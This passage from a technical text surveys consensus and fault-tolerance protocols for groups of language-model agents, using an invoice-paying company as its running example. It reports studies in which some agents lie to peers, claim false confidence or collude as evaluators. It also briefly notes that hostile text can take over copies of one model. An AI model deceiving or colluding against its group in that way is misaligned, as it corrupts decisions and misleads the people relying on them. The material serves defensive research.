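The usual workaround comes from Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), which studies networks that are neither fully synchronous nor fully asynchronous. In one version, a maximum message delay exists but nobody knows it in advance. In another, the network may behave arbitrarily at first but keeps to a maximum delay from some unknown moment on. Protocols for such networks never rely on timing for safety, and they decide once the network is stable enough. The paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize, and the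 award citation, DISC's *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (2007), credits it with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". A company that pays invoices can accept this tradeoff, because an unstable network delays payments but does not duplicate them.

### A leader, a majority and a log

Leslie Lamport's Paxos (1998) and Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout's Raft (2014) are the best-known protocols for members that only crash. Liskov describes an earlier one of the same kind, Viewstamped Replication, which she and Brian Oki developed in the 1980s without knowing of Paxos. One member acts as leader and orders the requests:

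1. An agent asks the leader to record a command, such as "agent B pays invoice 412".
2. The leader gives the command the next number in its log and sends it to the other members.
3. Each member adds the command to its own log once it has all the earlier ones, and confirms.
4. When a majority holds the command, counting the leader, the command is committed. The leader carries it out and tells the others.

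In Raft, the leader contacts the other members regularly, and a member that hears nothing for some time starts an election under a higher term number. Each member votes at most once per term, and a candidate needs a majority, so no term has two leaders. Members also refuse to vote for a candidate whose log is behind their own. Every majority of voters includes a member that holds the latest committed command, so the winner must hold it too. A command that had not reached a majority may disappear in the change, which is harmless because no member has acted on it yet.

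This solves the company's problem with the two replacement checkers, because only one of them can win the election for a given term. If the old checker was only slow, it resumes with an outdated term number, so the others ignore its requests and it can't commit anything. An agent must therefore never send a payment to the bank before the command to pay is committed. A false alarm triggers an unnecessary election, and repeated false alarms could keep the group electing leaders without making progress, which is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

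Replication requires commands that always have the same effect, and a language model's answers vary from run to run. Classical systems had a smaller version of this problem. In Harp, a file system that Liskov's group built on Viewstamped Replication, replicas would have diverged if each had read its own clock, so the leader worked out the result first and sent it with the command. Agents can do the same. One agent judges invoice 412, its decision goes into the log, and the other members record it without having their own models judge the invoice again. The group then tolerates that agent's crash but not its mistakes, since only one model has looked at the invoice. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* proposes having replicas share a log of evidence and a lineage of beliefs without requiring identical states.

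### When the leader may lie

Members of a Raft group accept what their leader sends, so a lying leader could send one command as number 413 to half of the group and a different command under the same number to the rest. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (PBFT; Castro and Liskov, 1999) handles this with signed messages, three phases and 3f + 1 members, of which up to f may be faulty. In the first phase, the leader proposes a command and a number for it. In the second, every member tells all the others which command it received under that number. A member goes on once it holds the leader's proposal and 2f matching messages, which means that three of four members, or five of seven, have endorsed the same command. A different command cannot gather as many endorsements for the same number, because at least one honest member would have had to endorse both.

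In the third phase, members announce that they have finished the second, and each carries out the command once it has 2f + 1 such announcements. This phase protects the decision if the leader is replaced. Liskov explains that a new leader cannot simply ask members which command belongs to a number, because as many as 2f of them might give the wrong one. These are the f liars and f honest members whom the old leader misled. Liskov's principle is that "we can trust the group but not the individuals", so members have to prove what they report by showing the 2f + 1 signed messages behind it.

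A client accepts a result after f + 1 matching replies, because at least one of them must come from an honest member. Castro and Liskov's protocol does not rely on timing for safety, and for liveness it needs only that delays do not keep growing forever. It still needs 3f + 1 members, even though members sign every message, because a silent member may only be slow. Their replicated file service was only 3% slower than an ordinary one. For a group of agents, the model calls would probably cost far more than the protocol's messages.

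The guarantee depends on members failing independently. Castro and Liskov advise running different software, operating systems, passwords and administrators on each machine, and mention N-version programming as an option. Copies of one language model violate this assumption, since hostile text that takes over one will often take over the others. Ordinary code around the model can limit the damage somewhat by signing and sending the messages, so that a deceived agent can submit a wrong opinion but cannot send two partners different votes.

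### Letting the models negotiate

In several experiments, the models followed no set protocol and decided for themselves how to answer each other's messages. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of the problem, in which no members were faulty and all had to name the same bit, 0 or 1. Each agent could write only to its neighbours in a network, for enough rounds to let information cross the network.

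With 4 to 16 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in every run, and the weakest model, Llama 4 Scout, succeeded in 67%. Electing a leader was harder, because exactly one agent had to claim the post, and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded in only 19% of runs. When the researchers enlarged the network to 100 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to near zero on every task. In the transcripts, some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and some agents accepted false information from a neighbour without question.

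Models may also let irrelevant considerations influence an election, whereas a Raft member checks only the term number and the log before voting. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) told agents which model family they belonged to, sometimes falsely, and its transcripts show agents canvassing along family lines. One moved its vote to another candidate "as a fellow Gpt agent".

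*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) made the task slightly harder. Each agent started with a random number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on one number, with no reason to prefer any of them. In every round, each agent sent everyone a proposal and a justification, then voted to stop or continue. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds without success. A result was valid only if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it.

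Across 600 runs with no liars, the groups reached valid agreement in 41.6%. Most failures were timeouts, so the groups lost liveness far more often than safety. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. Warning that liars might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. An ordinary program would solve this game in one exchange by having every member broadcast its starting number and adopt the smallest.

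Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four lying agents to eight honest ones. The liars could send false proposals but had to send the same proposal to everyone, so they had less freedom than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem. Even with one liar, the success rate collapsed, again mainly because games timed out. The stopping rule contributed. With four liars, the group had twelve members and needed eight votes to stop, so if the liars always voted to continue, one hesitant honest agent was enough to keep the game going.

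Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared such groups with the theory by running a similar game with 15 honest agents on Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. Under the threshold n ≥ 3f + 1, a solution exists for up to seven liars, since 15 + 7 = 3 × 7 + 1. The models often failed with numbers of liars well below that limit. With six liars, no run succeeded, whether the agents had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that some algorithm works, not that a model picking numbers by its own judgement will succeed.

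Anand and Pappas then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that sorted the other agents' proposals and removed the f lowest and the f highest before an agent saw them. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter helped even when it removed more than necessary. When it was set for six liars and there were none, it raised success from 60% to 100%. Removing six values at each end of about fifteen leaves only two or three from the middle, so all the agents see almost the same few numbers and can agree more easily.

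The filter kept working even beyond the theoretical limit, but this is weak evidence about real attackers. The experimenters had told the lying agents to push towards the ends of the range, which is where the filter cuts. A liar that proposed numbers in the middle could get past it, as Anand and Pappas acknowledge. Many of their figures come from only 10 runs per setting, and some fluctuate as a result. With two liars, for example, the success rate was 40% with 10 rounds, 70% with 20 and 20% with 30.

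The success rates of the two studies are not comparable. Anand and Pappas counted any common number in the last round as valid, even if no honest agent had started with it. Their groups also had no stopping vote, so they could not time out in the sense used by Berdoz and colleagues. Both studies used small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

### Tests with stronger models

Gao (2026), in *Measuring Consensus in AI Agent Networks*, tested much stronger models, three from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family and three from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Each agent ran in its own software container and exchanged messages over a network. Each group had to plan how many workers a company needed in each of three roles. Every agent knew the general workload and one private fact about the coming week. After ten rounds, a program took the median of the agents' figures as the group's decision. Gao scored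 accuracy and agreement separately. A decision was accurate if each of its three figures was within one worker of the right answer, and the agents agreed if their own figures differed by at most one worker per role.

In the easier task, four agents had to combine their facts. When they could send explanations along with their figures, 92% of 240 runs succeeded, meaning they ended both accurate and in agreement. All three GPT-5.6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded every time. When the agents could send only figures, 3% of runs succeeded. In the harder task, six agents held facts that overlapped, such as two descriptions of the same contract in different units, or a contract and its cancellation. With explanations, 38% of runs succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded in all 40 of its runs, while none of the three GPT-5.6 models succeeded in more than five.

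In 72 of the 240 runs of the harder task with explanations, the agents still disagreed but the median was right. In 37 of the 240 runs with figures only, the agents agreed on a wrong answer. An agreement score alone would count the 72 runs as failures and the 37 as successes. The 72 runs also show that agents may not need to agree if ordinary code combines their opinions by a fixed rule, as Lamport's generals do.

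Gao's agents were never told to agree, and none lied. The models ran at low reasoning effort, and each task had only eight variants, repeated five times. The results therefore cannot show how strong models would cope with a lying member. They do suggest that small models' failures in simple number games are a poor guide to how strong models fail, since the strong models' difficulties lay more in working out the right answer from scattered facts.

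Strong models may also be more useful for designing protocols than for running them. In *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), agents using GPT-6.1 Sol searched for new consensus protocols over 20 rounds, and the researchers measured how quickly each candidate reached decisions. Once such a protocol is in use, ordinary code runs it without the models.

### A majority that changes its mind

In Paxos, a value that a majority has accepted stays accepted. Agents that discuss a problem revise their answers, so the majority answer can change. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of three agents whose first answers are 17, 17 and 13. After the agents read each other's reasoning, the first one notices its mistake and changes its answer to 13, which becomes the new majority. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned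 17.

Their protocol, Aegean, therefore waits for a majority that persists across rounds. A leader collects answers from a majority of the agents and sends the set to everyone. Each agent returns a revised answer, and the cycle repeats. The leader accepts an answer once at least α agents have given it in each of β consecutive rounds. With three agents and α = β = 2, a group that answers 13, 13 and 17 in two consecutive rounds finishes after the second. In the example above, the count restarts when the majority changes to 13, and the group finishes after round three if 13 keeps its majority.

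On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, accuracy was 85% when the leader accepted the first majority (β = 1) and about 98% when the majority had to last two rounds. Waiting longer took more time without improving accuracy. In a test with five agents on olympiad problems, three matching answers were as accurate as four or five, at about 43%, and a single answer was almost always wrong.

Aegean changes the consensus guarantee so that the protocol may output several answers over time, provided that each is at least as good as the one before. Every output must also be at least as good as the best first attempt within some majority of the agents. Ruan and colleagues prove both properties under two strong assumptions, one of which is that agents fail only by stopping and that fewer than half do so. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, describe how a leader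 that lies wastes every round in which it makes the proposal. Even an honest but weak leader can get its poor answer accepted by a majority vote.

The second assumption is that an agent that reads a set of answers returns one at least as good as the best of them. Ruan and colleagues tested it by letting a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, and a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B, read each other's solutions. They concluded that the assumption holds because Llama improved greatly and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed, but their results support only a tendency, which is too weak for a proof. On 90 competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 was right on 63, and Llama was right on 49 after reading DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so on at least 14 problems Llama read a right answer and returned a wrong one.

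The proof that Aegean always finishes also has a gap. It covers only the basic protocol, in which the leader can output an answer after two rounds of revision. Agents that keep changing their answers might never satisfy the added rule about α and β, so the experiments had a five-round limit.

Most of the practical gain is speed. Agents can take very different amounts of time to answer the same question. In one round of competition problems, the fastest of three models took 5.8 seconds on average and the slowest took 370.6. Aegean stops as soon as enough agents agree and cancels the remaining work. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a system that waits for every agent in every round. With commercial models, Aegean took 8.0 seconds per problem on GSM8K, while the other system took 49.2. On olympiad problems, the times were 198.8 and 543.6 seconds. On local hardware, Aegean was between 1.2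 and 20 times as fast, with the largest difference under the heaviest load and when the other system was allowed six rounds. Aegean's accuracy stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the slower system's. Any system that stops early would get part of this speed advantage.

### Agreement on meaning, or none

Members of a PBFT group compare commands bit by bit, but two agents can express the same judgement in different words. Aegean's leader compares answers by exact match, by text similarity or with a language model as judge. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (Xu and Ounis, 2026) presents a protocol for groups of at least 3f + 1 members, up to f of them liars, in which the members may also decline to agree. In each round, every agent submits a verdict and its reasons. If at least 2f + 1 members give the same verdict for sufficiently similar reasons, the group commits to both.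 If at least 2f + 1 verdicts match but the reasons differ too much, it commits to the verdict alone. Otherwise it aborts and records why. Either commitment carries the signatures of 2f + 1 members, so an outsider can check it later.

Aborting keeps safety but gives up liveness for that one question, as when a pair of agents refers every disagreement to a clerk. However, Xu and Ounis proved that, at the same level of guarantee, a group that compares reasons can settle no more questions than one that compares verdicts. In their tests, the two rules committed on exactly the same tasks, which made up 72% of the total when the liars chose their answers in advance and 64% when the liars could first read everyone else's.

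Comparing reasons also caught few liars. The protocol used a small language model to turn each agent's reasons into a list of numbers, then measured the angle between the lists. It allowed an angle of up to 0.65 radians from a central member, but a tenth of the honest agents were more than 0.99 radians from the group's centre. Liars who gave the majority's verdict for false reasons were closer than that, and 90% of the most evasive ones passed. A simple comparison of words did much better. Requiring a stricter answer format shrank the spread of honest answers about twentyfold, which is another reason to prefer fixed formats over free text.

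Xu and Ounis also found a flaw in their own protocol. Five of eight honest agents judged the evidence for a claim insufficient, and three judged that it supported the claim. Two liars voted with the three, and the published rule broke the five–five tie in favour of "support". Because five votes met the quorum of 2f + 1, the group issued a fully signed commitment to the honest minority's view. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed the flaw and reduced the share of settled tasks by at most 2 percentage points. The theorems about the protocol were correct, but none of them covered this case.

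### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Consensus protocols agree on which command comes next and keep all copies consistent, but they don't check whether the command is a good idea. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a command that deletes a system's only usable backup. If a legitimate leader proposes it in the right form, Paxos, Raft and PBFT will all replicate it correctly, and every copy will carry it out. The paper proposes that a group of validating agents judge whether a command is a good idea before it is executed.

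Lamport and colleagues had already separated the two questions in 1982, requiring that loyal generals follow the same plan and that a few traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. They did not try to define a bad plan. In their example of a majority vote, a few traitors can change the result only if the loyal generals were almost evenly split, in which case neither option could be called bad. This argument assumes that the loyal generals' opinions are sound, but loyal agents that share a model can all follow the protocol perfectly and hold the same false opinion.

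Suppose the company has four agents judge each invoice separately, lets ordinary code run the agreement, and pays only if at least three of them approve the same payment. The agents would split two against two on about 1.3 invoices a month, which would go to the clerk. Slips alone would produce a wrong payment about once in six years. All four agents would still approve the 5 misleading bills each month, and the log would record each payment once, in order and identically on every machine.

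The log does make those bills easier to catch. A program can stop a second bill for the same goods by comparing it with earlier payments, but if its record of them is out of date, it will miss a payment that another agent made a minute ago. If every payment first has to be committed to the shared log, the leader can compare each new one with all earlier entries before adding it, and the other members can repeat the comparison before they confirm.

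## Limiting the influence of unreliable agents

When four agents judge an invoice separately and ordinary code counts their verdicts, one agent's mistake affects only one vote. In many groups, however, agents read and build on each other's messages, so one mistake can spread to all of them. Suppose a company's mail agent wrongly notes that a supplier has cancelled an earlier bill. The matching agent then accepts the supplier's second bill as a replacement, and the paying agent, seeing that the other two agree, accepts the mistake too.

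### How a mistake spreads

How far a mistake spreads depends partly on the communication graph, which specifies which agents can message each other. In a chain, each agent exchanges messages only with the agents directly before and after it. In a star, every agent exchanges messages with one central agent. A tree is a hierarchy of managers and subordinates, and in a complete graph every agent can message every other agent.

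*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error like an infection. In each round, an agent catches the error from each neighbour that holds it with probability β, and an agent that already holds it drops it with probability δ. While few agents hold the error, it grows or shrinks by a factor that settles at 1 − δ + βλ per round. Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records the links, a measure of how well connected the graph is. The error dies out if δ exceeds βλ. For seven agents and β = 10%, that gives:

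| Graph | Links | λ | Share of errors agents must drop per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 6 | 1.85 | 18% |
| Tree (one root, two managers, four others) | 6 | 2.00 | 20% |
| Star | 6 | 2.45 | 24% |
| Complete | 21 | 6.00 | 60% |

The model closely matched the measured spread in groups of language model agents, including the fast spread in highly connected groups and in groups with a hub. But β and δ had separate values for each graph, so the match is weak evidence that the model could predict how a new group would behave.

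Links also help agents correct each other. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compares a chain, where a single agent makes each update to a running result, with groups that average several agents' updates at every step. If each update adds a random error of typical size σ, the error after t steps is about σ√t. Averaging k independent updates reduces the error per step to σ/√k, so the chain accumulates √k times as much error. The predicted factor was 2, and the measured factors were 1.77 against a star and 1.69 against a mesh, where agents message each other directly. The measured factors may be lower by chance, but correlated errors would also lower them.

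More links between agents average out independent mistakes but also spread errors faster. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) studies when at least one graph of a given size can have enough links for good answers but few enough for errors to die out.

The structure of a group can matter more than the model it runs on. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) injected faults into the messages between agents. Switching to a flat structure rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while switching to another language model rescued only 0.2% to 4.5%. The harm from a lost message depended on its content and on whether later agents could find the same information elsewhere.

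Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models*, trained a program to design a new communication graph for each task. They made one agent produce wrong outputs on GSM8K's arithmetic problems. Accuracy with the generated graphs fell from 94.1% to 93.8%. It fell by more than 2 points with a complete graph, and by nearly 13 with DyLAN, an earlier system with a changing network of agents. Jiang and colleagues say their method builds in redundancy, but the score that guided the design covered only predicted accuracy and cost. A simpler explanation is that fewer agents read the wrong messages in a sparse graph. The researchers chose the faulty agent from the non-critical ones, so the test does not show what happens when a hub fails.

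### Discarding extreme messages

An agent can also protect itself by ignoring the most extreme messages it receives. Anand and Pappas's filter did this for number games in which every agent heard every other. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes a rule for any graph, where F is the number of faulty neighbours an agent wants to withstand:

1. The agent collects its neighbours' values and compares them with its own.
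2. Among the values above its own, it discards the F highest, or all of them if there are F or fewer.
3. Among the values below its own, it discards the F lowest in the same way.
4. It averages the remaining values with its own and sends the result to its neighbours.

The rule can fail even when no agent is faulty. Suppose six agents must agree on the amount owed on a disputed invoice. They form two trios, and each agent communicates with the other two in its trio and with one partner in the other trio. One trio starts at 500 euros and the other at 400. With F = 1, each agent in the first trio receives 500 twice and 400 once, and discards the 400. Each agent in the second trio likewise discards the 500. No agent ever changes its value, although at least three agents would have to be removed to disconnect the rest. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) uses a similar example to show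 that high connectivity is not enough.

The property that matters is r-robustness. A graph is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group has a member with r or more neighbours outside its own group. The graph with two trios is only 1-robust, because no agent has more than one neighbour outside its trio. A complete graph of six agents is 3-robust. In that graph, each agent in the first trio receives the value 400 three times and discards one. Averaging the rest gives 460 euros in the first trio and 440 in the second, and the gap keeps shrinking in later rounds.

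*Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries* (2011) proves that honest agents following the rule agree on a value between their lowest and highest starting values if the graph is (2F + 1)-robust and no honest agent has more than F faulty neighbours. Removing up to F faulty neighbours from each agent lowers the robustness to F + 1 at worst. Of any two groups of honest agents, one must then have a member with at least F + 1 honest neighbours outside the group. That member can discard only F of them, so at least one of the two groups must take account of a value from outside. The paper also shows that the rule can fail on a 2F-robust graph.

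A complete graph has the highest robustness possible for n agents, which is n/2 rounded up. Seven agents can therefore reach robustness 4, enough to guarantee success with F = 1. They can do so with 18 of the 21 possible links, since three of the agents don't need direct links to each other. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) shows how to reach the maximum with as few links as possible.

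Text answers have no highest or lowest value, so agents that exchange text need a score for each message before they can discard the worst ones. How well this protects the group depends on where the scores come from.

### Six faulty members out of seven

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, scored each answer by the confidence of the agent that gave it. They report that groups of language model agents reached the right answer when 85.7% of their members were faulty, compared with the third that classical protocols can tolerate.

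Each group had seven agents. The researchers called six of them malicious, but these were weaker models that tried to answer correctly. One version grouped GPT-4o mini with six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the other grouped Llama 3.1 8B with six copies of Llama 3 8B. Each test used ten questions, chosen so that the strong model did well and the weak one did badly.

Even so, the GPT-3.5 agents were often right. In a pilot on arithmetic problems, the seven agents averaged 63% to 71% accuracy before they exchanged any messages. Even if the strong agent made no mistakes, the six "malicious" ones must have been right at least 57% of the time. A group like this often has a correct majority from the start.

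In the main method, each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. With the GPT models, the agents stated their own confidence. This worked on arithmetic, but the group decided correctly on only 20% to 40% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game.

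The 85.7% result comes from the Llama models. Their confidence came from a classifier trained on the model's internal activations for answers labelled right or wrong. In separate tests, the classifier distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 84% to 85% accuracy on arithmetic and 93% to 95% on the safety questions. All six weak agents started with wrong answers, yet the group chose the right answer on every question in every graph.

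In a complete graph, all seven individual agents also ended up with the right answer, but only three did in a chain and only two in a star with a weak agent at the centre. This is consistent with the right answer spreading only from the strong agent to its direct neighbours. Links between agents can spread corrections as well as errors, as long as the receiving agent can tell them apart.

The result does not contradict the bound of n ≥ 3f + 1, which concerns whether honest members can agree under the worst possible behaviour by the others. With six faulty members out of seven, there is only one honest member, so agreement among honest members is trivial. Zheng and colleagues instead measured whether a group can pick out a right answer when one is present. Their weak agents followed the protocol, sent everyone the same message and did not falsify their confidence. The experiment therefore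 shows that a good checker can find one right answer among seven, at least on ten selected questions. In the number games of Berdoz and colleagues, where the liars tried to do harm, a single liar was enough to make most groups fail.

Under the confidence rule, the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence, so one dishonest agent that claims a confidence of 1.0 for a wrong answer can outweigh six honest agents that report 0.9 for another answer.

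### Receivers that do their own scoring

Lee, Yun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested exactly this attack in May 2026 and proposed a defence called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC). It ignores what senders report about themselves:

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer between 0 and 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours.
3. It scores each answer it receives, after working through the problem independently.
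4. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to F of the lowest.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for T rounds. Each agent makes one model call at the start and two per round, one to score all incoming answers together and one to revise, so n agents make n(1 + 2T) calls. The experiments used seven agents and six rounds, which takes 7 × 13 = 91 calls per question, compared with seven for a simple vote.

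The method requires an (F + 1)-robust graph, a weaker condition than the one for numbers. This condition ensures that every agent still has at least one message to read after discarding F, and that the group does not split into isolated parts. The guarantee is also weaker. Any answer that a reliable agent keeps scores at least as high, by that agent's own scoring, as the worst answer from the reliable agents, but it may still be wrong.

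In most tests, four strong agents worked with two weaker ones and one adversary. The adversary sent a weak model's answer to a different question and claimed a confidence of 1.0. In the test on HMMT competition problems, four strong agents faced three adversaries. The table shows the accuracy of the strong agents in a complete graph:

| Questions and strong model | Before messages | After confidence weighting | After SAC |
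|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 81% | 50% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 83–85% | 17% | 82% |
| HMMT competition problems, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The confidence-weighted method of Zheng and colleagues made strong agents much less accurate, while SAC mostly preserved their accuracy. But in all three cases, the strong agents would have done slightly better by ignoring the other agents. SAC helped more with small models. On 500 mathematics problems, strong agents running Qwen3-4B improved from 68% to between 71% and 72%, and the weaker agents gained 13 to 17 points. An answer to a different question is easy to spot, so an attacker that sent a plausible wrong answer to the right question would be a harder test. Lee and colleagues list the single type of adversary among their limitations.

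### Choosing the best answer without a leader

A group can also have separate evaluators score the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, by Jo and Park, proposes a protocol without a leader, because a lying leader can waste many rounds. Worker agents answer the question in parallel. Evaluators then score every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual errors and faulty logic, and share their scores with each other.

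Each evaluator combines the scores for an answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the score lists. With a single criterion this is the ordinary median, so a score of 0 or 100 moves the result about as little as one that is only slightly off. The answer with the highest combined score wins. All honest evaluators apply the same calculation to the same scores, so they reach the same result without another round.

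On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, the method answered 71 correctly, compared with 64 for a two-thirds majority vote and 50 for a simple majority vote. The researchers did not run those votes. They assumed that the leader would propose an answer ranked about a third or half of the way down the list, because it could still win enough votes. The comparison therefore shows that taking the best-scored answer beats taking a lower-ranked one, and the gap with real votes may be smaller.

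The protocol has a clearer advantage in time. It took about 221 seconds however many agents lied, whereas leader-based protocols took longer with each consecutive lying leader. In exchange, the protocol assumes a known maximum message delay, which real networks may exceed.

On one question, Jo and Park also added colluding evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The group still chose a right answer with six colluders. With seven, it chose the colluders' answer, although honest evaluators were in the majority.

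### Members that degrade without stopping

The methods so far treat every question separately, so an agent's past errors do not count against it on the next question. *MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents whose work gets worse while they keep replying on time and in the right format. This may happen because a provider changed the model behind the agent, or because the agent's context filled with old or damaged text. Engineers call this a gray failure, and a regular signal that the agent is still running does not reveal it.

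In MeshHeal, a neighbouring agent with the same skills scores each output three times between 0 and 1 before the group uses it. If the median score is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores vary widely, two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If the average of their new scores is 0.40 or lower, they write replacements, which another agent merges into one. In an audit of 64 outputs, this step corrected 15 of 32 wrong answers and made 1 of 32 right answers wrong.

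The slower part decides whether to keep using the agent. For each output, a program calculates how far the agent's score falls below its healthy neighbours' recent average on the same kind of work. It averages the last eight of these shortfalls (x̄) and compares the result with the neighbours' own average shortfalls:

z = (x̄ − median) / max(median − 25th percentile, 0.10)

When z reaches 1.2, the group puts the agent on watch, and two reviewers check everything it produces. The group isolates the agent after two consecutive updates with z ≥ 2. Healthy agents scored 0.89 on average and degraded ones 0.08, a shortfall of 0.81. If the denominator is at its minimum of 0.10, each bad output adds about 1 to z, so the group isolates a completely failed agent after its third bad output.

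Other agents then route work around the isolated agent. Each agent tracks how many steps away the nearest agent with each skill is, and forwards work in that direction. An isolated agent counts as having no skills, so these distances change, but it still passes on messages. After being isolated for ten tasks, it can receive a trial task, and good results let it return in stages.

The main experiment had six agents, two of which switched from a large model, GPT-OSS-120B, to the tiny Llama 3.2 1B:

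| Method | Accuracy with two degraded agents | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony (parallel plans and a vote) | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | 74.6% | 178,000 |

In a longer test where the agents degraded and later recovered, MeshHeal isolated them after 8 and 12 tasks on average and returned them to normal work about 45 tasks after they recovered. In that test, its accuracy was almost the same as Symphony's (81.2% against 80.6%), at less than half the cost. In networks of up to 576 agents, it isolated every degraded agent, even with under 1% of the possible links.

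The large gap between the two models made the failures easy to see, though MeshHeal also found both degraded agents when the large model was replaced with Gemma 3 4B, which is stronger than the original replacement. A more serious weakness is that MeshHeal compares agents with their neighbours. If a provider quietly switched all of the company's agents to a worse model, every score would fall together, no agent would score noticeably below its neighbours, and the reviewers would be worse too.

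### When the receivers judge badly

All these defences depend on an evaluator that can tell good answers from bad ones. In one of Jo and Park's examples, the evaluators gave a wrong answer a combined score of 83.0, while two right answers scored 80.4 and 55.6. One evaluator, GPT-4o, gave 94 to a different wrong answer and 82 to the right answer that eventually won.

Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, tested a system that gives each agent a credibility score, using different models as the judge. After every question, the judge rates the group's answer and how much each agent contributed to it, and the agents' scores rise or fall accordingly. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, weighting agents by credibility usually improved accuracy, even though three of the five agents were trying to mislead the others. When the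 small Llama 3.2 3B judged instead, the accuracy of the best-performing group on arithmetic fell by 54%.

GPT-4o mini was a poor judge of code. On 50 programming problems, a single agent solved 32% before it talked to the others, while the group with credibility scores solved 12% to 16%. Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that using a stronger model as the judge raises the question of why that model should not do the task itself. Their adversaries were also mild, since some switched to the right answer during the discussion. On arithmetic, a plain majority vote did better than the credibility scores.

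An agent that judges badly can also discard correct answers. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give its neighbours' correct answers low scores and so stay wrong. The company's misleading invoices could cause this across a group. Suppose four agents use SAC with F = 1 on a second bill for goods already paid for, and only one of them has seen the earlier payment. The other three judge the bill genuine, so each gives the objection the lowest score, discards it and approves the payment. Under MeshHeal, reviewers who thought the bill genuine would replace the objector's verdict with their own and lower that agent's score.

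The objecting agent can avoid this by including the number of the earlier payment in its message, so that ordinary code, rather than the other agents, can check the objection.

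## Recovering from a crash without repeating actions

Ordinary code can check an objection against the record of earlier payments only if that record is complete. If an agent crashes after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, the agent that resumes the work may pay it again. Recovery therefore has to be fast without repeating finished actions.

### Availability and repair time

Availability is the share of time during which a system works. Let M be the average time a system runs before it fails and R the average time it takes to repair. Then

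availability = M / (M + R) = 1 / (1 + R/M)

Suppose the company's agent runs for 10 hours on average before it crashes and needs an hour to get back to work. Its availability is 10/11, or 90.9%. Halving the repair time gives 10/10.5, and doubling the running time gives 20/21. Both equal 95.2%, because availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time, R/M.

Over 210 hours, the agent with faster repairs crashes about 20 times, while the agent that runs twice as long between crashes does so about 10 times. Each crash could lead the agent to repeat a payment, a risk that availability does not measure.

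*MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) applies these measures to groups of agents. Here a failure means that the agents' reasoning has drifted off course, and repair time runs from when the system detects the drift until the agents are back on track. In 200 simulated runs, the median repair took 6.21 seconds, and the system ran for 6.73 seconds on average between repairs. The paper concludes that repairs took about 8% of the running time. By the formula above, they took 48%, and the system was working for the other 52%. The 8% comes from 1 − R/M, which is a lower bound on availability, not the share of time spent on repairs.

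The simulation also set the repair times itself, from about 4.5 seconds for a retry to 12 seconds for a human approval, so they do not show how long real agents take. Repair time is measured from detection, so a wrong payment that nobody notices adds nothing to it.

### Retries and supervisors

The simplest way to recover from a crash is to try again. Jim Gray of Tandem Computers, which built fault-tolerant machines, explained in 1985 why this often works. Testing removes most of the bugs that recur reliably, so those that remain are mostly elusive ones that rarely recur. Gray called them Heisenbugs, because they tend to vanish when a programmer looks for them. Of 132 software faults in the error logs of one Tandem program, only one recurred on retry.

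If a bank's web service fails on one call in 100 at random, three calls in a row will all fail about one time in a million. Retries help less when the service is overloaded, because they add to the load, so programs usually wait longer after each failure.

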